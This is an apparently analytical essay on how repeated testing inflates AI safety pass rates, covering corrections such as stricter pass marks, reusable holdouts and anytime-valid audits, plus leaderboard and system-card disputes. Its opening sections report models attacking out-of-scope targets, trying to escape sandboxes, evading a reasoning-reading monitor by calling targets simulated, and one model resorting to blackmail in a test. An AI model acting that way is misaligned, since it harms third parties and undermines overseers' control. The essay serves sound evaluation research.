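Anthropic writes that its audit before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audit had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the same audit ten times as many times would have given a more precise score for the situations it covered, but would still have missed this one.

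The incidents also show that a result can depend heavily on one feature of a test. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 session shortly before harmful steps and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A test that grades the model's first reply after an instruction would therefore show a 10% failure rate, while a slightly longer test would show 60%. The real sessions lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

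A monitor that reviews a model's actions and written reasoning after the fact to catch reckless behaviour had a similar gap. On the Mythos 5 session it flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, openly described its target as real, and the monitor flagged about half of its actions during the attack with the reasoning left in.

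Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release is an example of the selection problem. It had trained two versions, one of which included early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on the safety evaluations, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Those evaluations did not include the situation in which the exercises would have mattered most. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

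### What a better score on the replication shows

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated scenarios with the same features and made them a standard part of its testing before release. One is a security exercise with no permitted solution. Another is a coding task that can't be completed without probing the limits of the model's isolated environment. A third copies parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action, tried to leave its environment, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

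| Model | Security exercise | Isolated environment | Hugging Face scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be noise in 150 runs, and it is probably a real improvement. Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, until it analysed these incidents. It attributes the newer models' lower rates to training changes made for other reasons. If so, the replication had little influence on those models and is close to a fresh test of them. Both models also did much better than Mythos 5 in the second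 scenario, which covers ordinary software work.

A low rate in the security exercise is a weak guide to real behaviour. Opus 4.7 took part in one of the real incidents, yet its rate in the exercise is lower than that of either newer model, though a gap of 9 to 11 points in 150 runs could partly be chance. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for another incident, and the released model has the second-lowest rate. The first two scenarios also rank the eight models quite differently. Their rates have a correlation of only about 0.2, which becomes slightly negative without Mythos 5. In the Hugging Face scenario every model has a perfect score. Eight models are too few to estimate τ, but the results of different kinds of test clearly differ by much more than sampling error.

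The replication also can't recreate the most important feature of the original, a real target. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Anthropic is cautious about the absolute rates for this reason, and because the AI system that runs the scenarios actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In reruns of the original session, a plain statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its planned route. But after a separate incident with the same model, the AI Security Institute found that explicitly telling it there was a real person on the other side did not lower its rate of attack, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*.

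From now on, the replication will help to decide which models Anthropic releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a section on publishing harmful content to public package registries in the safety report for the later Mythos 5.2. A fall in the rate of such publishing from one model to the next would be good news, but weaker evidence than the first fall, because the developers will have seen the scenario and worked on it.

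How far a pass rate overstates robustness depends on how closely the training resembles the test. Anthropic now trains models on tasks it has made impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The replicated security exercise is also an impossible task. A model could learn to stop whenever a task has no permitted solution, almost never misbehave in that exercise, and still repeat the Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and assumed that it had permission to attack. Anthropic found that this behaviour depended on whether the model thought it had authorization, which a scenario about impossible tasks barely tests.

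## Statistical corrections for a pass rate after many attempts

Statistics can correct a pass rate for the number of attempts, but not for mismatch error, which comes from differences between the test and real use. The several correction methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know and how much of a small test they use up.

### Stricter pass marks

The simplest correction is to require a better score when there are more attempts. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the released configuration fails on fewer than 2% of prompts of the tested kind. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% should meet the pass mark at most 5% of the time. On 500 prompts, such a configuration has four or fewer failures 2.8% of the time and five or fewer 6.5% of the time, so a developer with one attempt can allow up to four failures.

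Under the union bound, a developer with a hundred attempts has to divide the 5% by a hundred, which allows 0.05% per attempt. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% shows at most one failure 0.046% of the time, so the pass mark drops to one failure.

| Attempts planned | Most failures allowed in 500 | Chance that a configuration with a true rate of 2% passes | Chance that one with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
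|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.26% | 54% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.046% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.004% | 8% |

With these marks, at most 5% of searches end in the release of a configuration that fails on 2% or more of prompts, even if the scores are correlated. This guarantee holds only if the developer sets the maximum number of attempts before the first test, and either writes all the configurations in advance or learns only "pass" or "fail" from each test and stops at the first pass.

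The last column shows how the correction affects a good safeguard. A safeguard whose failure rate is a quarter of the limit usually passes when it is the only candidate, but it fails 71% of the time when the developer plans a hundred attempts. A larger test fixes this with fairly little extra effort. With 1,200 prompts, the mark for a hundred attempts allows up to nine failures, and the good safeguard passes about 92% of the time.

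Developers often don't know how many attempts they will need. They can instead allow attempt t an error probability of 5%/(t(t + 1)), because these probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The first attempt can then pass with up to three failures, and the ninth with at most one. The tenth to the 34th attempts pass only with no failures. After that, even zero failures on 500 prompts is not enough to pass, and the developer needs new prompts.

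When a developer wants to keep updating a safeguard after it passes, the correction has to cover every sequence of passes and failures. Five updates give 31 possible configurations, and if the 5% is split evenly among them, each can pass with at most one failure. In their work on reusing test data, Feng and colleagues loosen this limit by transferring an approved update's share of the 5% to later updates. A developer who is confident in all five updates can assign the whole 5% to the first. Each update can then pass with up to four failures, as long as every earlier one passed. The first update that fails ends the series, because none of the 5% is left for later updates.

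### Certifying settings from a list

Some parts of a safeguard, such as a classifier's threshold, can change without any retraining. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure for choosing such a setting:

1. The developer finishes training the model, lists the settings to consider and picks the highest acceptable failure rate.
2. The developer runs every setting on prompts that played no part in the training. For each setting, the developer calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were at the limit.
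3. The developer keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the length of the list. The simplest correction is again to divide the 5% by the number of settings.
4. The developer releases any setting that is left.

With 95% probability, every setting that survives step 3 has a true failure rate within the limit. The guarantee covers all of them at once, so the developer can choose among them using the same data, for example by taking the one with the fewest wrongful refusals. If no setting survives, the developer has no setting with this guarantee.

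The division in step 3 is unnecessary when the settings have a natural order. In fixed-sequence testing, the developer tests the settings in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe, uses the full 5% level for each, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Later unsafe settings don't increase the risk of certifying at least one unsafe setting, because they are tested only if the first has already passed.

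Suppose a developer tests a hundred thresholds on one classifier, using 500 harmful prompts and a 2% limit on the share let through. With the simple correction, a threshold can let through at most one prompt and still pass. If the developer instead tests the thresholds in a fixed sequence from strictest to loosest, each can let through up to four, the same number allowed when testing a single threshold. The developer can then release the loosest threshold reached before a fifth harmful prompt gets through, which blocks the fewest ordinary requests of those that pass.

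The developer must choose the order without looking at the results. The two thresholds that Sharma and colleagues tuned at Anthropic have no obvious joint order, since loosening one and tightening the other could help or hurt. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data. The developer can also start at several points on the list and divide the 5% among them. With ten starting points, the mark is two failures.

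The method also works for graded harm scores between 0 and 1, with a more general formula for the p-value. If the scores are all 0 or 1, this formula is a little stricter than the exact binomial calculation and would allow three failures instead of four. The method can also handle several limits at once, such as one on failures and one on wrongful refusals.

As with any fixed list, the guarantee doesn't cover a setting that the developer adds after reading the failed prompts.

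### A safety test that runs once

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas et al., *Science*, 2019) describes a design that doesn't restrict the search. The algorithms split the data in two and use the first part to search for a good candidate. They then run a safety test, using the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the user's limit, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

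The chance of returning an unsafe candidate is at most the error rate that the user chose. The developer doesn't have to count the attempts on the first part of the data, because none of them used the second part. The developer only needs to leave the second part unread until the final test and accept that the method may return no candidate.

Suppose the developer splits the 500 prompts in half. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% has a 3.9% chance of at most one failure on the 250 reserved prompts, so the pass mark is one failure. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.5% passes 64% of the time. A corrected pass mark on all 500 prompts would pass that safeguard more often if the developer plans up to five attempts, but less often if the developer plans more. Tuning on only 250 prompts is also noisier, so the search may settle on a slightly worse candidate.

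The reserved part can also be too small to be useful. Ruling out a 2% failure rate takes at least 149 prompts without a failure, which is about the most that the NAAIMES proportions would reserve from 500. If the candidate fails, the developer can reuse the reserved prompts only with a correction for a second attempt.

### The reusable holdout

A reserved set that stays reliable over many uses would avoid that problem. The best-known proposal is Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015. It adds random noise to what the developer learns. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a width set by a scale σ.

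Adapted to failure rates, with a tuning set that the developer can see and a locked set that the developer can't, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The person who holds the locked set chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. The algorithm adds noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. The developer submits a configuration.
3. If the budget is used up, the algorithm refuses to answer.
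4. Otherwise, it measures the configuration's failure rate on both sets. It compares the gap between the two rates with the working threshold, plus new noise of scale 4σ.
5. If the gap is smaller, it returns the rate on the tuning set. The developer, who could calculate that rate anyway, learns only that it roughly holds up.
6. If the gap is larger, it returns the rate on the locked set with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws a new working threshold.

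The developer uses up the budget only by overfitting, so it can make very many submissions if most of its tuning-set results also hold on the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true rate. The holder must know the maximum number of submissions in advance because the noise scale depends on it.

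One test of a version of Thresholdout used artificial data, with 10,000 examples in each of the training and holdout sets and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. An analyst chose variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst's estimate was accurate to within the threshold of four percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

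A safety test is a much harder case. For a safeguard that fails on 2% of prompts, the answers should be accurate to about one percentage point to be useful. With a hundred submissions, 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, the constants in the proof require a locked set of about 140 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. But changing the constants doesn't solve the underlying problem.

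With 500 locked prompts, each prompt moves the failure rate by 0.2 points. The noise has to be considerably larger than that to hide the influence of any one prompt, but the quantity of interest is only ten prompts in total. If the holder sets σ to 0.2 points, the noise in the comparison in step 4 has a standard deviation of nearly 1.3 points, enough to hide the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate. Even then, a single correction would leak a lot of information about the locked prompts. By the formula of Dwork and colleagues, changing one locked prompt could make some outcomes up to 7.4 times more likely, while the proof requires a factor very close to one.

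Two variants suit safeguards somewhat better. The first reacts only when the tuning set gives too flattering a result, so gaps in the harmless direction don't use up any budget. The second, SparseValidate, adds no noise, answers only yes or no, and limits the number of alarms. The counting is the same as for pass-or-fail feedback, so a hundred submissions with at most one alarm have the same 2.3% upper bound as a hundred attempts with one earlier pass. For ranking contestants on a leaderboard, Hardt says the Ladder is more accurate than Thresholdout.

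### Shrinking the winning score

The methods so far limit how often a bad safeguard gets through. A developer may instead want the best single estimate of the top-scoring safeguard's failure rate. To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend combining the score with a prior and reporting the result instead of the raw score. The beta distribution is a convenient prior for failure counts, and it works like a set of earlier prompts with known results.

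Suppose the true failure rates of a developer's candidates average 2%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The matching beta prior is worth 783 prompts with 15.7 failures. If the best candidate shows four failures in 500, its estimated rate is

(15.7 + 4) / (783 + 500) ≈ 1.5%

The test alone gave 0.8%. As in Senn's drug example, the number of candidates doesn't change the estimate if the prior is right. But the estimate is an average, and with this prior the 95% upper bound for the same candidate is about 2.1%, so four failures don't quite support a claim that the rate is below 2%.

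The result depends heavily on the spread of the candidates, which developers rarely know well:

| Standard deviation of the true rates | Worth of the prior in prompts | Estimated rate after 4 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 3,135 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 points | 783 | 1.5% |
| 1 point | 195 | 1.1% |

A developer can estimate the spread from the scores of the rejected candidates, but with a few dozen candidates and rare failures, most of the variation in those scores is noise. Shrinkage also assumes that the winner was not built from the test's failed prompts. If the winner were a blocklist of those prompts, the formula would return a low failure rate that gives no information about how often it fails on other prompts.

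### Conditioning on having won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winning candidate's estimate and confidence interval without a prior, using the distribution of scores that candidate would get when it comes out on top. The guarantee applies to the selected candidate, whatever the true values are. The method needs estimates that roughly follow a bell curve, with known standard errors and correlations, which is hard to satisfy with only one or two failures. Researchers are still developing variants, such as the one in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026).

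*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a similar, simple rule that can handle counts. If the candidates' p-values are independent, the developer can make a claim about the winner at the 5% level when the smallest p-value is at most 5% of the second smallest. The rule doesn't use the number of candidates, because a longer search already tends to lower the second-smallest p-value.

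For example, suppose a developer tests several configurations, each on its own 500 prompts, and wants to show that the winner's failure rate is below 2%. The winner fails once, giving a p-value of 0.046%. If the runner-up fails four times, its p-value is 2.8%. The ratio of the winner's p-value to the runner-up's is then less than 2%, so the developer can make the claim. If the runner-up fails twice, its p-value is 0.26%, the ratio is 18%, and the developer can't make the claim.

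A strong runner-up therefore weakens the case for the winner. When two candidates are nearly tied, luck may well have decided between them, and the confidence interval for the winner can become extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues limit this width with a hybrid method. It uses a small part of the allowed error for an ordinary corrected interval, similar to one from the union bound, and this second interval caps the width of the first.

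Testing each configuration on separate prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts available for each one. A developer who compares ten configurations with 500 prompts in total has only 50 for each, and a configuration that passes all 50 could easily still have a 2% failure rate.

### Stopping a test at any time

Testers often check results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. This is another form of selection, because they can stop at a lucky moment. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to see it fall below 5% eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

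Anytime-valid methods avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a failure rate of 2% or more, and bets that the true rate is 0.5%. The developer starts with one unit of money. After each prompt, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result under the 0.5% rate, divided by its probability under the 2% rate:

- a safe answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015
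- a failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25

If the true rate is 2% or more, the bets don't make money on average, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every prompt, stop as soon as it reaches 20 units, and claim a rate below 2% with 95% confidence.

With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after 198 prompts, and each failure adds about 92. A test with a fixed sample size needs only 149 prompts without a failure, so being able to stop at any time requires about 50 more. After 500 prompts, the stake has reached 20 if there were at most three failures, while a fixed test allows four. The method requires little prior knowledge, because a poor guess for the failure rate (0.5% here) makes the stake grow more slowly but doesn't make the claim less valid.

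The guarantee covers the decision to stop testing, but not tuning the safeguard. Each prompt must be new to the configuration being tested. If the developer changes the safeguard after a failure, testing must restart with a stake of one unit and new prompts. A developer who allows for a hundred configurations also needs each configuration's stake to reach 2,000, which takes just over 500 prompts without a failure.

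Zhou and colleagues apply this kind of test to audits in which the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next cases. Because the auditor deliberately looks for failures, such an audit can't estimate an average failure rate. Zhou and colleagues instead test two hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sufficiently common group of inputs on which its performance falls below a set threshold. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a given number of cases.

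The audit has found a weakness if the evidence rules out the first hypothesis, and the system has passed this audit if the evidence rules out the second. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit and if the auditor is strong enough to find a failure mode whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget is spent. A developer can therefore stop early after finding a failure, but needs to spend the full budget before declaring a pass.

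In one experiment, an AI system extracted social information, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that didn't know the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations on science questions, an auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weakness. These passes were statistically correct, because a pass meant only that this auditor would not find a failure.

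### Repeated updates in medical software

Medical regulators face a similar problem when a company keeps updating approved software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study a danger that drug researchers call bio-creep. Companies can often get a new drug approved by showing that it is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. If each new drug is compared with the last one approved, a series of small permitted losses can add up to a large one.

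They simulated this for diagnostic software with a margin of five percentage points on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so both were 1.25 points worse after every two updates. A policy that compared each update with the latest approved version let both decline substantially. In another simulation, a policy that compared updates only with the original version did badly because it allowed later versions to lose whatever earlier ones had gained.

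The same drift could affect a safeguard. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the failure rate by less than half a point over the previous version, for example because it cuts wrongful refusals. If ten updates each raise the rate by 0.4 points, the developer accepts them all, and the rate climbs from 2% to 6%. If the developer instead compares each update with the best version so far, they reject the second one.

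Feng, Emerson and Simon propose two policies that require an update to hold up against every version approved before it. As in fixed-sequence testing, the tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so they need no correction among themselves. The first policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. Each new round of tests uses part of an error budget, which the company gets back when the round drops out of the window. The second policy gives the company more budget when an update is clearly better than the previous benchmark. Both policies controlled the drift in simulations. They rely on patient data collected after each update was proposed, so they don't solve the problem of reusing old test data.

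The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting companies make changes without a new review if they had already described those changes and a protocol for checking them. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that the paper didn't specify what the protocol should contain.

For companies that reuse test data, the FDA's guidance on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in images recommends drawing test cases at random from a growing database, limiting how many times each case is used, logging every access, and showing the algorithm's developers only summary results. These measures limit feedback much as the Ladder and the locked set do, but without a calculated error rate. The 2022 paper on test reuse by Feng and colleagues, which allows only one bit of feedback for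 each update, had four FDA employees among its six authors, but it is a research proposal, not agency policy.

### The test size that rare failures require

Every correction above assumes a test large enough to support the claim for a single attempt, which already takes many prompts when failures are rare. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p prompts with no failures, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts.

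*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to public safety benchmarks. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, which sells security testing and so has an interest in the limits of benchmarks, but the central results are easy to check by hand. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 1% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance (0.99⁵²⁰) of passing all of them, while a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have about a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰). If a model passes all 520, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, as Kaur states.

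A clean result is likewise weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are lower. A clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds that a model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14, but it divides the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 1.3. Kaur also finds that, for failure rates below about one in 70,000, no benchmark of up to 100,000 prompts can halve the odds of a given rate against a rate half as large.

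These figures assume independent prompts. If a benchmark has ten variants of each template, with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, its 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

The number of clean prompts needed to rule out a failure rate depends much less on the number of attempts than on how rare the failures are. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence, using the union bound for a hundred attempts.

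| Failure rate to rule out | One attempt | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 76,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 760,000 |

Correcting for a hundred attempts makes the required test about 2.5 times as large, and ruling out failures that are ten times rarer makes it ten times as large. To support the modest claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% after a hundred attempts, a developer needs more than three times the 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed.

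Evaluators can run more informative trials instead of more prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so failing to break a model would cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers try, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

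To use such a result, the developer has to know how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Laboratories often build suitable unsafe models for comparison, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their testers break those models.

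## What published reports disclose about the number of attempts

Every correction for repeated testing needs facts about the search, and usually only the developer has them. To judge how far to discount a pass rate, a reader needs to know four things:

- how many configurations the developer tried
- what each test run revealed to the developer
- which tests guided the work
- which tests the developer ran only once, after tuning had ended

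Suppose a company reports that its safeguard failed on 4 of 500 prompts, or 0.8%. By the exact binomial method, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate depends on how the company got that result:

| How the company got the result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| It ran the prompts once, on a configuration it had already chosen | 1.8% |
| It planned up to 100 attempts, saw only "pass" or "fail", and stopped at the first pass | 3.1% |
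| It made 100 attempts and saw the score after each one | about 72% |
| It read the failed prompts after each attempt | no limit |

The last two rows are worst cases, and the studies of benchmark reuse suggest that the real overstatement is often much smaller. But a reader who sees only "0.8%" can't tell which row applies.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of unreported attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its match-ups.

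Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 anonymous versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

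To see how much this could help, they simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and recorded how the best score rose with the number of versions. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. By the formula for the best of k draws, these gains imply standard deviations between versions of 65 and 27 points, respectively.

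LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the simulation, saying that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily and that the resulting gain therefore doesn't reflect anything about the Arena. LMArena, which runs the site, estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes. It adds that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

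LMArena has a point, since the simulated versions differed in true quality and part of the simulated gain was therefore real. The part that comes from luck depends on the number of votes. For a model that has had n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about

347 / √n points

After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's rating is 6.3 points, and the best-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high. Uneven match-ups make the standard error larger.

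*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the gain higher, at about 45 points for the best of 27 versions with human voters. Averaging over several AI judges and several wordings of their instructions cuts the gain to 32 points. The paper estimates the noise by resampling 4,676 Arena matches. With so few matches, the noise is probably larger than it would be for a newly launched model, which typically has about 3,500 votes.

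Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score is selecting for favorable noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the higher-scoring version was probably better, though perhaps not by 38 points.

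### Fresh votes after release

LMArena kept private testing but changed how it labels the results. In its reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Under its September 2025 policy, the score of any privately tested model is preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that LMArena publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per company.

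Votes cast after a model's release work like a new test because they had no influence on which version the company chose. They correct the score even if nobody knows how many versions lost. But if the Arena also counts the earlier votes, the new ones only dilute the bias. LMArena estimates a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes, which 2,000 new votes would reduce to 6.6 points. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the bias at once.

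Under its 2025 policy, the Arena also shares conversation data from private tests with companies to help them improve their models. A company can use this data to tune its model to the kinds of prompts that Arena users write. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human voters, so the result may not carry over to the live site. If it does, new votes from the same users would not reveal that the gain is narrow, because the model really would be better at pleasing them.

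### How many hidden attempts a result can survive

When a company doesn't publish the number of attempts, a reader can still ask how many it would take to undermine the result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for leaderboards. It uses the published margin between two models to calculate the largest number of private versions for which the margin is still good evidence that the company has a better model.

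The union bound gives a similar count for safeguards. Suppose a company claims, based on 500 prompts, that its safeguard has a true failure rate below 2%. The table shows how many configurations it could have tried before the claim no longer holds with 95% confidence.

| Failures in 500 | Attempts the claim can survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,218 |
| 1 | 108 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 |

A reader can probably trust the claim if the test found no failures, since few teams test 1,200 versions by hand. If it found four, trusting the claim requires believing that the company tested only one version. As with the other uses of the union bound, these counts hold only if the company wrote its configurations in advance or learned nothing except that earlier ones had failed. Yang and Chen's method also doesn't cover versions that a company builds in response to its benchmark results.

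The effect of hidden versions on the best score also depends on how similar they are. With typical settings, 27 related versions inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Similarity has to be measured on the score that decides the ranking, because it can differ from similarity on individual questions. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the correlation between versions was about 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the overall score, a plain average of two benchmarks in which the smaller one accounted for 91% of the variance. Small categories likewise contribute a disproportionate share of the variance when a safety suite averages over harm categories of very different sizes.

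Yang and Chen checked 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the margin was too small to show a real difference even if the company had only one version, so hidden attempts didn't matter. One of the other three would no longer show a real difference if the company had three or more versions.

### The dispute over Claude 4's tests

A similar argument arose over safety reports in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the two models, describes tests on "multiple" snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. The company generally repeated all its evaluations on each snapshot.

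The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued on an AI safety forum that Anthropic's test results were hard to interpret. If Anthropic runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and stops when enough of the tests pass, the released model is guaranteed to pass. It would pass even if it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, had learned the right behaviour only in the tested cases, or got lucky where similar models would have failed. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested an early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, but had not tested the released model.

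Nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to run some tests only on the final model, as a condition for release, but conceded in a footnote that if the model fails such a test, the company will try to fix the model, and the test will then guide the work after all. The company could still run some tests much less often than others.

One co-author of the card replied that this was a poor description of how Anthropic had worked. The team had mostly searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and made little use of fixed sets of prompts. It had also left some bad behaviour largely alone. For example, it didn't train specifically against the blackmail the model resorted to in one test scenario, because it didn't understand the cause and the only available fix was to train on examples just like the test. The co-author accepted that nostalgebraist's description fitted more mundane behaviour, such as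 refusing harmful requests, and that searching for bad inputs only delays the problem, since a team can keep changing the model until its best search finds nothing.

The concession about refusals is the most important part of the reply for safeguards, because refusal training is a safeguard and the card reports a pass rate for it. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.30 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, picking the best of ten equally good snapshots would make the failure rate, measured at 1.57%, look only about 0.24 points too low. The number of snapshots therefore matters less here than the feedback the fine-tuning team received. According to the card, Anthropic's experts promptly shared their findings with that team, which used them to improve later versions. The score would be much less reliable if those findings included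 the failed prompts than if they only summarized which topics were weak.

Another co-author described the stopping rule differently, saying that Anthropic kept going until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. When a test had strongly influenced training, the team gave more weight to other tests. The separation wasn't completely strict, and the team didn't deliberately keep any test unused until the end, but the co-author thought it had separated the tests enough not to worry.

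The same co-author argued that testing many snapshots can add evidence, because if the final model were hiding its real behaviour, earlier and less capable snapshots would probably have slipped up at some point and the team would have noticed. This argument is plausible for deception, but it doesn't apply to a pass rate that rose because developers patched particular failures.

A written record would help, because even someone who had worked on the assessment could not reliably recall which problems the team had tried to fix. In the exchange, the first co-author initially wrote that the team had not tried to reduce the model's habit of taking drastic action on its own initiative, but later retracted this because there had been some mitigation.

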